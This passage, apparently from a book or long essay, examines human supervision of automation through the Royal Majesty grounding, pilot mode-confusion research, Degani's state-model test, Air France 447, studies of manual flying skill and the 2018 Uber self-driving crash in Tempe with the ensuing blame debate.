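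| By 22:00 | The second buoy in the traffic lanes never appears | The second officer tells the captain that he has seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report and does nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship suddenly swerves | The second officer switches to manual steering, and the ship grounds five minutes later |

The echo at 18:45 probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. It happened to appear at about the time, bearing and distance at which the chief officer expected the correct buoy. The second officer later said that he had checked the satellite position, which showed the ship on track, and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy." The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket that are not normally visible from the traffic lanes.

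The captain visited the bridge repeatedly and asked about both buoys. But he checked the ship's progress using the radar map and the positions on the chart, and both came from the faulty receiver. The shallow-water alarm might have given 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it at zero metres, the setting used in harbour.

Of these cues, only the fishing boat's call seems reasonable to ignore. It conveyed no urgency, and the fishermen were also talking to each other in Portuguese. The NTSB blamed the officers' "overreliance" on automation, a word open to the same objection as "complacency", but it also gave more specific reasons, including the design of the alarms and the lack of formal training. The evidence about the mode is much stronger than at Strasbourg, because an automatic logger on the bridge took its data from the receiver. It printed the same false speed of 12.7 knots from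 early in the voyage until the ship reached Boston.

### What pilots know about their modes

Accidents cannot show how often crews who land safely have such misunderstandings. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied this in two stages. They first asked airline pilots to describe their experiences with flight computers, and watched crews learning to fly computerised cockpits for the first time. They collected incidents from both sources and sorted them by type.

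Sarter and Woods grouped many of the difficulties under three questions that Wiener had heard pilots ask about automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Pilots lost track of which target the computer was following and were surprised by mode changes they had not commanded. They had trouble predicting how a change to one phase of the flight would affect a later one. Most of the difficulties arose in unusual situations and when several modes interacted.

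Sarter and Woods found that trouble came more often from moving between levels of automation while the computer kept flying than from taking over by hand, which is where public discussion tends to focus. Pilots changed modes most during climb and descent, which were already their busiest periods. Many had settled on a few familiar methods and "escaped" to the simpler knobs on another panel when the route computer became too complicated. This worked well enough in normal flying, so they had little reason to learn the rest of the system. Two pilots with different habits could also find it hard to check each other's work.

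In the second stage, an experiment, twenty experienced airline pilots flew a scenario on a simulator built to teach pilots to use the flight computer. Sarter and Woods planned the scenario's events to test what the pilots knew about the modes, whether they could apply that knowledge, and whether they could keep track of what the computer was doing. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but unusual situations with little time exposed gaps in their understanding that routine flying would not reveal.

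The scenario consisted of situations already known to cause trouble, so the results indicate where pilots' knowledge fails but not how often that matters in an ordinary flight. The simulator also reproduced only part of the job. But the participants were qualified pilots working with equipment they used professionally, so one of the main objections to complacency experiments with students does not apply.

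### Whether pilots read the mode display

When the A320 changes mode, a box appears around the new mode's name for ten seconds. The Commission of Investigation calculated that a pilot can read the name only when looking within about two degrees of it. A pilot looking at the centre of the main flight display may notice that something has changed but cannot tell what. A pilot concentrating on the navigation map may miss the box completely.

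Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 airline pilots during a one-hour flight in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at speed, altitude and other basic readings far more than at the mode display. They often did not confirm modes they had selected and often missed mode changes the computer made. Some looked at the name of the mode but did not work out what it meant for the flight.

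In later eye-tracking work, Björklund and colleagues found that pilots paid very little attention to the mode display when they were not expecting a change. This is a serious weakness, because pilots most need to notice unexpected changes. The habit isn't necessarily careless, since speed and altitude change constantly and will eventually reveal most serious errors, while the mode display stays the same for long periods. But it fails when there is little time, as at Strasbourg, or when the basic readings are also wrong, as on the *Royal Majesty*.

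### When a user's model is too coarse

A pilot can also read the display correctly and still wrongly predict what the machine will do, because his or her understanding of it leaves something out. Asaf Degani, a researcher at NASA, developed a way to find such gaps without waiting for an accident. He drew a machine as a state diagram, with a circle for each state and an arrow for each event that moves the machine between states. He then drew a second diagram of how the user believes the machine works and compared the two.

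One of his examples was a car's cruise control. Here is a simplified version, in which the driver has stored a speed of 65 miles an hour and "off" clears it.

| State | What sets the speed now | If the driver's foot comes off the accelerator | If the driver presses "resume" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | The driver's foot | The car slows down | Nothing happens |
| Standby, after braking | The driver's foot | The car slows down | The car goes to 65 and holds it |
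| Engaged | The cruise control | The foot is already off | No change |
| Overridden, with the driver pressing the accelerator to go faster than 65 | The driver's foot | The car returns to 65 and holds it | No change |

Many drivers probably have a simpler model with two states, "the car is holding its speed" and "I am driving". Three of the four real states feel like "I am driving" because the speed follows the driver's foot. Suppose a driver with the cruise control set to 65 presses the accelerator to pass a lorry at 75, forgets that the cruise control is on, and then takes an exit with a bend meant for 35. The driver lifts off the accelerator and expects the car to keep slowing down, but it slows only to 65 and holds that speed.

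The general test is short. Write *δ*(*s*, *e*) for the state the machine enters when event *e* happens in state *s*, and *g*(*s*) for the state in the user's model that stands for *s*. The user's model is detailed enough if, for any two machine states *s* and *t* and every event *e*,

if *g*(*s*) = *g*(*t*), then *g*(*δ*(*s*, *e*)) = *g*(*δ*(*t*, *e*))

In words, if the user treats two states as the same, then the same event must lead from both to states that the user also treats as the same. The two-state model fails this condition when *s* is standby, *t* is overridden and *e* is lifting the foot. The driver treats both states as "I am driving", but lifting the foot leaves the system in standby in the first case and changes it from overridden to engaged, or "the car is holding its speed", in the second. The driver can't predict which will happen by watching the road.

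Splitting "I am driving" into two states, with the cruise control overridden or not, removes this failure. But "resume" does nothing when the cruise control is off and speeds the car up when it is in standby, so the driver must also distinguish off from standby. The driver now has four states to track and needs a dashboard light to tell them apart. The designer could instead simplify the machine, for example by making the cruise control cancel itself after a long override. Degani later worked with Michael Heymann on a method for running the two diagrams side by side and searching for every mismatch, which a computer can do for machines far too large to check by hand.

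On the bridge of the *Royal Majesty*, the central console looked the same whether the position came from satellites or from dead reckoning. The autopilot corrected for a current when it had satellite positions, but let the ship drift when it had only dead reckoning. An officer who relied on the console could not have predicted which it would do, so the console fails the test. The console and the letters on the receiver would together provide sufficient information.

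The A320 panel would probably have passed the test, because it displayed the name of the mode and "-3.3" is different from "-33". The test checks whether the necessary information is displayed, but not whether a tired or busy person will notice a decimal point, so designers need to watch real users too. The test also requires a list of the machine's states, which a neural network may not have.

### Changes to displays and training

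The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations concerning the crew* (1993) records that investigators approved the French authority's first measures a month after the Strasbourg accident. The authority warned operators that crews could confuse the two descent modes and asked them to check their procedures. The Commission's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993) called for the panel to show its values in unambiguous units and for the main flight display to show the selected angle or vertical speed. It also proposed showing the descent profile graphically, because crews had a detailed map of their horizontal position but nothing comparable for height.

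Airbus changed the window so that a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute now appears as "-3300", according to the FAA. This should help under both of the leading hypotheses, because even a pilot who dials 33 from memory will see two unexpected zeros. It is much harder to estimate how many errors the change has prevented. If pilots made one lasting error every 100,000 hours, they would have made about 14 in the 1.4 million hours that A320s had flown by the end of 1992. If the new window halved that rate, they would have made about seven in the next 1.4 million hours. Even if the change had made no difference, two counts could differ by that much through chance about one time in five.

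Procedures are a weaker remedy. Air Inter already required its pilots to announce mode changes, but the Strasbourg crew mostly did not. Sarter and Woods objected to training that gave pilots recipes for particular tasks. They wanted pilots to learn how the whole system fits together, and to keep learning after they qualified. Some indirect evidence supports this. When researchers tested pilots on automation scenarios, performance was related to how the pilots understood the automation, but not to their flying hours or experience with automation. This does not prove that teaching a better understanding would improve performance, because more capable pilots may both understand the automation better and perform better.

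Mode confusion has persisted. In 2013 a Boeing 777 struck a sea wall at San Francisco and three passengers died. The pilots expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed, but it had entered a mode that did not do so. Designers have since proposed displays that mark each reading the autopilot is controlling, for example with a green border, so that pilots can see the mode on the readings they already check.

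For ships, the NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, and bridge systems that compare positions from independent receivers. The autopilot's manufacturer reprogrammed its equipment to meet a newer data standard. These changes address the specific faults well, but it would be hard to measure how many groundings they have prevented.

The evidence is better for a warning that does not depend on the crew's understanding of the modes. A ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of flying into the ground, whatever the autopilot is doing. In the five years before the United States required it, airliners there flew into the ground under control 2.8 times a year on average. Over the following decade and a half, they did so about once every two years. Other safety measures changed in the same period, so the device may not account for the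 whole decline. But in at least 35 of 64 confidential reports of such warnings between 1983 and 1991, crews said the warning had prevented an accident.

The A320 at Strasbourg did not have a ground proximity warning system. French tests in the 1970s had produced so many false alarms that the government did not make the system compulsory, and Air Inter decided against it. Later versions gave fewer false alarms, and by January 1992 the airline had started to buy them for its A320s but had not yet installed any.

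## Air France 447 and the loss of manual practice

On 1 June 2009 the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected without warning, at night over the Atlantic, and the crew stalled the aircraft within a minute. All 228 people aboard died. Two other explanations have stronger evidence than the common claim that the accident shows airline pilots have forgotten how to fly by hand.

The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, which recovered the flight recorders from the seabed after 23 months. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The one at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, less than half as many as his colleague.

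An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. On the A330, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under "normal law", the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, but this protection was absent under the "alternate law" that took effect that night.

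| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | What happened | What the crew had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Ice crystals block the probes, the autopilot disconnects and the control law changes | An alarm for the autopilot, but no message about the probes |
| 0:05 | The pilot flying has pulled the nose up, and the stall warning sounds twice | Two fragments of a recorded voice, each under a second long |
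| 0:11 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and notes the alternate law | False airspeeds, but usable readings of pitch and height |
| 0:31 | The left-hand airspeed recovers, about 50 knots lower than at the start | A correct speed that nobody has reason to trust |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up | The voice, and soon a strong shaking |
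| About 1:00 | All three airspeeds agree, at 185 knots, near the top of the climb at 38,000 feet | Correct speeds on every display |
| About 1:40 | The captain has just returned. The measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops | Silence from the warning, and a height falling by 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2:10 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns | A warning that seems to object to the correct action |
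| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea | |

At the end the aircraft was falling about as fast as it was moving forward, with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon.

### What the crew could have worked out

Several computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest that the aircraft was at risk of flying too fast. The blocked probes also made the displayed height drop by about 330 feet, so the pilot flying may first have pulled up to regain height he had not lost.

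The climb itself was visible. The other co-pilot noticed it and told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough. Even without a speed reading, the height showed where this would lead. With no spare thrust, an aircraft that climbs *h* metres slows from *v* to

√(*v*² − 2*gh*)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. At about 240 metres a second, a climb of 900 metres costs 40 metres a second, a sixth of the speed, before allowing for drag. The engines were at first producing less thrust than level flight required, which made the loss worse. The BEA thought that a better grasp of this physics could have helped the pilots considerably.

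A later simulation of the first minute showed that if the pilot flying had left the sidestick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but hardly changed height. No instrument displayed the angle of attack, and his colleague could not easily see how he was moving the sidestick.

### The warning that stopped

The computers ignored the angle of attack whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The stall warning therefore required two conditions:

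measured airspeed ≥ 60 knots, and angle of attack > warning threshold

When the aircraft was deep in the stall, air met the probes at such a steep angle that the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. It restarted ten times, and at least twice he seems to have responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. In the terms of Degani's test, silence could mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that it was stalled too deeply for valid readings, and these two states required opposite actions.

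This fault cannot have caused the stall, because it appeared only after the warning had sounded correctly for 54 seconds. The BEA thought that by then it was probably too late to recover. The fault made the captain's task much harder, because he had missed the beginning and returned to the cockpit to hear a warning that kept starting and stopping.

### Surprise, false cues or lost skill

Surprise best explains the first few seconds. The pilot flying had been uneasy about the storms ahead, and when the autopilot disconnected he moved the sidestick almost from one side to the other. In 2003 the pilots of another A330, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM, also pulled up hard when their probes iced over. But they pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

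The BEA also studied 13 earlier cases of false airspeed in cruise on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. It found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure for false airspeeds. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and many pilots who described such events had thought it inconsistent with the rest of what they saw. Yet apart from deliberate descents, every aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of its altitude. Air France 447 differed in that the pilot kept the nose up, and the investigators admitted that they could not explain this as easily as his first reaction.

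Thirteen safe outcomes are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If one crew in five lost control after such a failure, there would still be about a one in 18 chance of seeing 13 failures without an accident. In autumn 2008, Air France had judged from its own incidents that flight safety was not immediately at risk.

False cues may partly explain the persistence. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display, shows a pilot which way to steer. The bars disappeared and came back several times, and for most of the long stall warning they were in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thought it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow them. It inferred this from a reconstruction, because the recorders did not store the position of the bars. The bars cannot explain how the climb began, because they were missing for most of the first 20 seconds. The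 pilot may also have misread the aircraft's shaking. Training material linked shaking to flying too fast as well as to stalling, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. He later said he had the impression that they had speed, and he moved the thrust levers to idle.

The case for skill decay is the weakest, because neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude, so they had no such skill to lose. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, knowing the warning was coming. All three pilots had done an exercise on false airspeeds in the previous 15 months, but it was set just after take-off and set off no alarms. The BEA suggests that the pilot flying may have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off. If so, he applied a drilled rule in the wrong situation, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

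Skill decay could still have contributed. In the first hours of training, every pilot learns to lower the nose in a stall, but rarely needs to do it afterward. An internal Air France review in 2006 found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly by hand, but it did not establish whether they had once flown better.

AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal found the airline and the manufacturer "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to the trade magazine Airways, the court held that the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including icing of the probes and inadequate pilot training. Improved probes had reached Air France six days before the crash, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Both companies said they would appeal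 (Newsday, 2026). The verdict assigns legal responsibility for now, but it can't establish how much surprise or false cues in the cockpit contributed to the crash.

### Tests of experienced pilots

Experiments give better evidence about how flying skills decay. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They had lost little of their skill at handling the controls but had forgotten much of the procedures.

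Airline pilots are different because they fly constantly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, with nearly three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a navigation computer. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

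They still flew fairly well by hand. The table shows how many of 48 assignments of each kind they missed on the arrival.

| Error | With the autopilot | By hand, without a flight director |
|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0 | 1 |
| More than 300 feet off altitude | 1 | 5 |
| More than 10 knots off speed | 4 | 7 |

Navigation without the computer went much worse. The pilots had to rely on older radio beacons, which all had learned to use but none still practised with. Almost all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot made no significant error. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight up to date is "flat-out intellectual work". Bainbridge thought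 a plant operator needs the same kind of running picture before taking over.

The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator is wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
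| All airspeeds are wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The last fault closely resembles the one on Air France 447. Nearly every pilot came close to a stall, but 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning. Half of them then set off the warning no more than twice, and the others between 4 and 13 times. The pilots had evidently kept the basic response to a stall despite years of automated flight. However, the 747 warns of a stall by shaking the control column, which is harder to miss than a recorded voice among other alarms.

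Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about, roughly every two minutes. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). The researchers favour the explanation that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their own skills in use. With 16 pilots, the first correlation is very imprecise, and it may arise because less capable pilots both daydream more and navigate worse.

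The study also lacks earlier scores for the same pilots, so it cannot measure how much skill they had lost. It probably overstates the danger on a real flight, because the experimenters had told the second pilot not to point out mistakes. But its pattern matches the results of the 1971 study, which included a test before the break. Together, the two studies suggest that pilots lose the ability to navigate and diagnose faults sooner than the ability to handle the controls.

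### What regulators and airlines changed

Air France gave its A330 and A340 pilots an extra simulator session in the summer of 2009, covering high-altitude flight in alternate law and approaches to a stall. The BEA asked European regulators to require regular practice of this kind and to include surprise in the training. It also asked them to review the conditions that silenced the stall warning and to consider an angle-of-attack display.

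In January 2013 the FAA urged US airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. That November it issued a rule requiring simulator training in full stalls, false airspeed readings and recovery from upsets, which are unintended extreme attitudes or speeds. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. European rules required airlines to provide upset training from 2016, and from December 2019 new airline pilots also had to practise recoveries in a real aeroplane.

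It is hard to show that this training works. In the 747 study, pilots whose airlines had given them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, possibly because the practice covered only a few familiar faults. In an earlier experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found that airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented as in training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. In a more encouraging simulator study by Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018), pilots who had practised varied and unpredictable failures coped better with a new one than pilots who had practised in a predictable order. This supports the demand for surprise in training, but a test soon after training is little evidence of how pilots would handle a failure five years later.

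Accident counts won't settle the question soon. In 2014 an Indonesia AirAsia A320 and an MD-83 flying for Air Algérie also stalled at high altitude, killing 162 and 116 people. With Air France 447, that makes three such accidents in six years. If the underlying rate stayed the same, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of no more than one in the next six years. The Paris verdict of 2026 concerned the training in place in 2009, so it is not evidence about the training that replaced it.

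### Whether the price is acceptable

Flying became far safer over the decades in which cockpits became automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that, worldwide, one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. A defender of automation can reasonably argue that this gain outweighs a few failed takeovers. Under normal law, the A330's default flight-control mode, the computers would have prevented the stall.

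The three high-altitude stalls give a rough estimate of the harm done by automation. They killed 481 passengers in a period when airlines carried about 17 billion, or one in 35 million. That is about 1 per cent of the risk in the 1970s. Better engines, weather radar and ground proximity warnings also reduced the risk, but automation would have been worth having even if it deserved only a small part of the credit. Still, the stalls account for more than a fifth of the risk that remained in 2008–2017.

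Airlines today take automation as given and decide whether to pay for another simulator session, but they cannot tell from the long-term safety record whether that session is worth its cost. More hand flying with passengers on board also has a drawback, since even the experienced 747 pilots held speed and altitude less accurately than the autopilot did. The skills that faded most in the experiments are ones pilots can also practise without touching the controls, by working out the aircraft's position and next step before they look at the computer's answer.

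## The Uber test car in Tempe and its paid supervisor

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Uber paid her almost entirely to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

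### Which parts were learned

The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. Its software detected objects, classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", predicted where it would go, and planned a path around it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not say which of these steps used it. Developers normally train the classifying step on labelled examples, because nobody can write out what a cyclist looks like in laser data. The later steps, as the NTSB describes them, read like rules that engineers wrote by hand:

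- The software gave most objects a goal. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
- To predict a path, the software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions. If the classification changed, it ignored those positions and started again.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal. The software could predict that someone would cross there only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and so could follow their movement.
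- If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, the software did nothing for one second while it rechecked the hazard. After that it braked hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies, but no alert sounded when the delay began.

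### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, because the new label has no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
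| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. The delay ends and an alert sounds |

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

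The software discarded Herzberg's track each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the rule about goals led the software to predict, wrongly, that she would move up the road with the traffic. Her actual movement was easy to extrapolate. She was about 10 feet from the median when first detected, and 1.7 seconds later she was entering the left through lane, which began roughly 20 feet from the median. If she kept walking at any pace between about 3.5 and 7 feet a second, she would be in the car's lane when it arrived.

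The one-second delay probably mattered less than the late prediction. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so even without the delay, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. With neither the delay nor that limit, braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph.

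The failure was silent for most of its duration. The software reported no fault, and the operator's tablet showed only the route and the car's movement. Someone watching the road could have seen Herzberg but had no way to know that the software kept losing track of her.

The fault lay partly in the rules, which engineers could read. A learned classifier may well fail to settle on a label for a person pushing a bicycle at night, and someone had to decide what the next step in the software should do when that happened. Uber had also foreseen that people might walk into the road. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that did so, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Yet the software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

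After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The newer software also classified Herzberg correctly, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from better rules and how much from better recognition.

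### The operator's job

Vasquez had worked for Uber's self-driving division since the previous summer. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), an account of the crash by Lauren Smiley, reports that operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour, with benefits. It also says that many had come from cleaning or delivery work. Operators had to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Vasquez had driven the same 11-mile loop more than 70 times with the software in control.

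When she started, each car had two people. The one in the driver's seat called out obstacles and signs, and the other used a laptop to check that the software had detected them. In autumn 2017 Uber put a tablet in the car for reporting problems and removed the second person. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more cars. Some employees heard that the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor.

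The change removed a colleague and much of the activity. Skitka's paired students missed as many unannounced events as students working alone, so a second person does not necessarily catch what the first one misses. But having to call out hazards makes the driver look for them, and a colleague in the next seat makes it harder to use a phone unnoticed. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs at work said they would not have done so with someone else in the car. Their claim is plausible, though they had an obvious interest in making it.

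Uber had cameras on its operators, but nobody watched the video live. Managers checked recordings occasionally, usually after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and fired nine of them. Uber did not record how many checks it made, so a violation rate can't be calculated. Vasquez's supervisor said he had never reviewed her recordings, and she had received a performance bonus in late 2017. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to say that operators were damaging cars nearly every other day and that each car needed a second person again.

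The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking could have provided another defence, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors would work perfectly, but when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, the car either stopped in time or slowed greatly. After the crash, Uber solved the radar problem by changing its own radar's frequency.

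### Where Vasquez was looking

The car was on public roads for 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. The NTSB measured Vasquez's glances from the video:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of moving time spent looking down at the bottom of the centre console | 34% |
| Longest glance, on the same stretch of road one loop earlier | 26.5 seconds |
| Glances down in nearly three minutes before the crash | 23 |
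| Of those, glances of at least three seconds | 7 |
| Last glance | About 5 seconds, ending 1 second before impact |

At 45 mph a car covers a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg about 243 feet ahead on a road with street lights. The NTSB calculated that a driver then had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully. That estimate seems low, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the whole braking time from the time to impact, even though a car covers less ground each second as it brakes. A calculation based on distance gives the driver about 2.6 seconds.

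This calculation leaves out the time a supervisor may spend waiting to see whether the car will brake by itself, as some of De Waard's drivers may have done in the automated convoy. A person driving an ordinary car brakes on seeing a pedestrian. Vasquez had reason to expect the car to brake, because its software had handled the route more than 70 times. Waiting even one second would have used up over a third of the time available.

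About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the supervisor that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

### How closely the experiments fit

Her job combined several conditions under which people in laboratory experiments miss failures: a machine whose reliability seemed constant, a very rare failure, no alarm, and something else to attend to. The NTSB cites the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, among others, and calls her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

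The experiments are only loosely comparable because the researchers assigned the competing tasks, whereas Uber prohibited phone use. According to records from the streaming service Hulu, a talent show began playing on Vasquez's account at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. She made that choice before the trip began, so boredom on the trip cannot explain it, and her longest glance away came only about 15 minutes into the drive. She may have learned on earlier shifts that looking away had no consequences, but the NTSB did not examine her earlier recordings for glances, so nobody has shown how such a habit developed.

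Laboratory studies therefore support the claim that someone in this job would check the road too rarely, but they do not show that such a person would put on a television programme. Better evidence for that comes from other workplaces. Wired describes a 2013 trial in which Google lent employees self-driving cars for their commutes. Although Google had told them to watch the road, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and the company ended the trial within weeks.

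It is also uncertain what Vasquez was looking at. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee and, according to Gizmodo, that she was only listening to the show. The camera's view did not include the bottom of the console, and Hulu's records prove that the show was playing but not that she was watching it. Her eyes were off the road either way, but if her lawyers were right, the distraction was closer to the competing tasks in the experiments.

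### The dispute over blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

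Marc Green, who writes about human error in accidents, accepts nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects this ranking. He objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB explains at length why people cannot watch a reliable machine for long, then names one person's failure to do so as the cause. In his view, calling this "complacency" attributes a predictable effect of the job to the operator's state of mind. He suspects that investigators follow an old convention of treating the last event before an accident as its probable cause and everything earlier as a contributing factor. He would ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death, a test that points to Uber, which had years to act, rather than Vasquez, who had seconds. He also puts much of the responsibility on Herzberg because she could have waited for the car to pass.

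The NTSB says that it does not assign blame, and its six recommendations went to regulators, a motor-vehicle association and Uber. None concerned the conduct of individual operators, so in practice it treated the crash largely as Green would. But readers outside the field are unlikely to know that the NTSB's "probable cause" is not meant to assign blame. Newsday (2023), for example, carried a news agency report that changed the phrase to "the main cause".

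Green overstates the difficulty of the job when he says that nobody could keep focused attention on the road for 73 circuits. The job did not require unbroken attention, because an operator who looked away for only a second or so at a time would have had a good chance of seeing Herzberg. He also argues that Vasquez could expect the car to signal in good time that it needed help, but that is the arrangement at Level 3. Uber had told its operators to watch throughout and to intervene without waiting for a signal.

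The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with what happens after an accident. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an accident, but this protects the technology at the operator's expense. A moral crumple zone forms when people blame an operator who had limited control over what the system did. She thinks this is most likely soon after a widely publicised accident. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not have known about the fault, and investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer by the time the press reported them.

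Tempe fits much of this description. Within days of the crash, the police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez, the operator. She had no control over the software, the disabled brakes or the decision to send her out alone. But she did control where she looked, so people blamed her for something partly within her power. The pattern also does not always hold. Elish applies the idea to the pilots of Air France 447 too, but in 2026 the Paris court held the airline and the manufacturer solely responsible.

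### The criminal case

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had another county decide whether to charge Uber because of a conflict of interest. In March 2019 that county's prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, according to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year’s self-driving car death*. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter.

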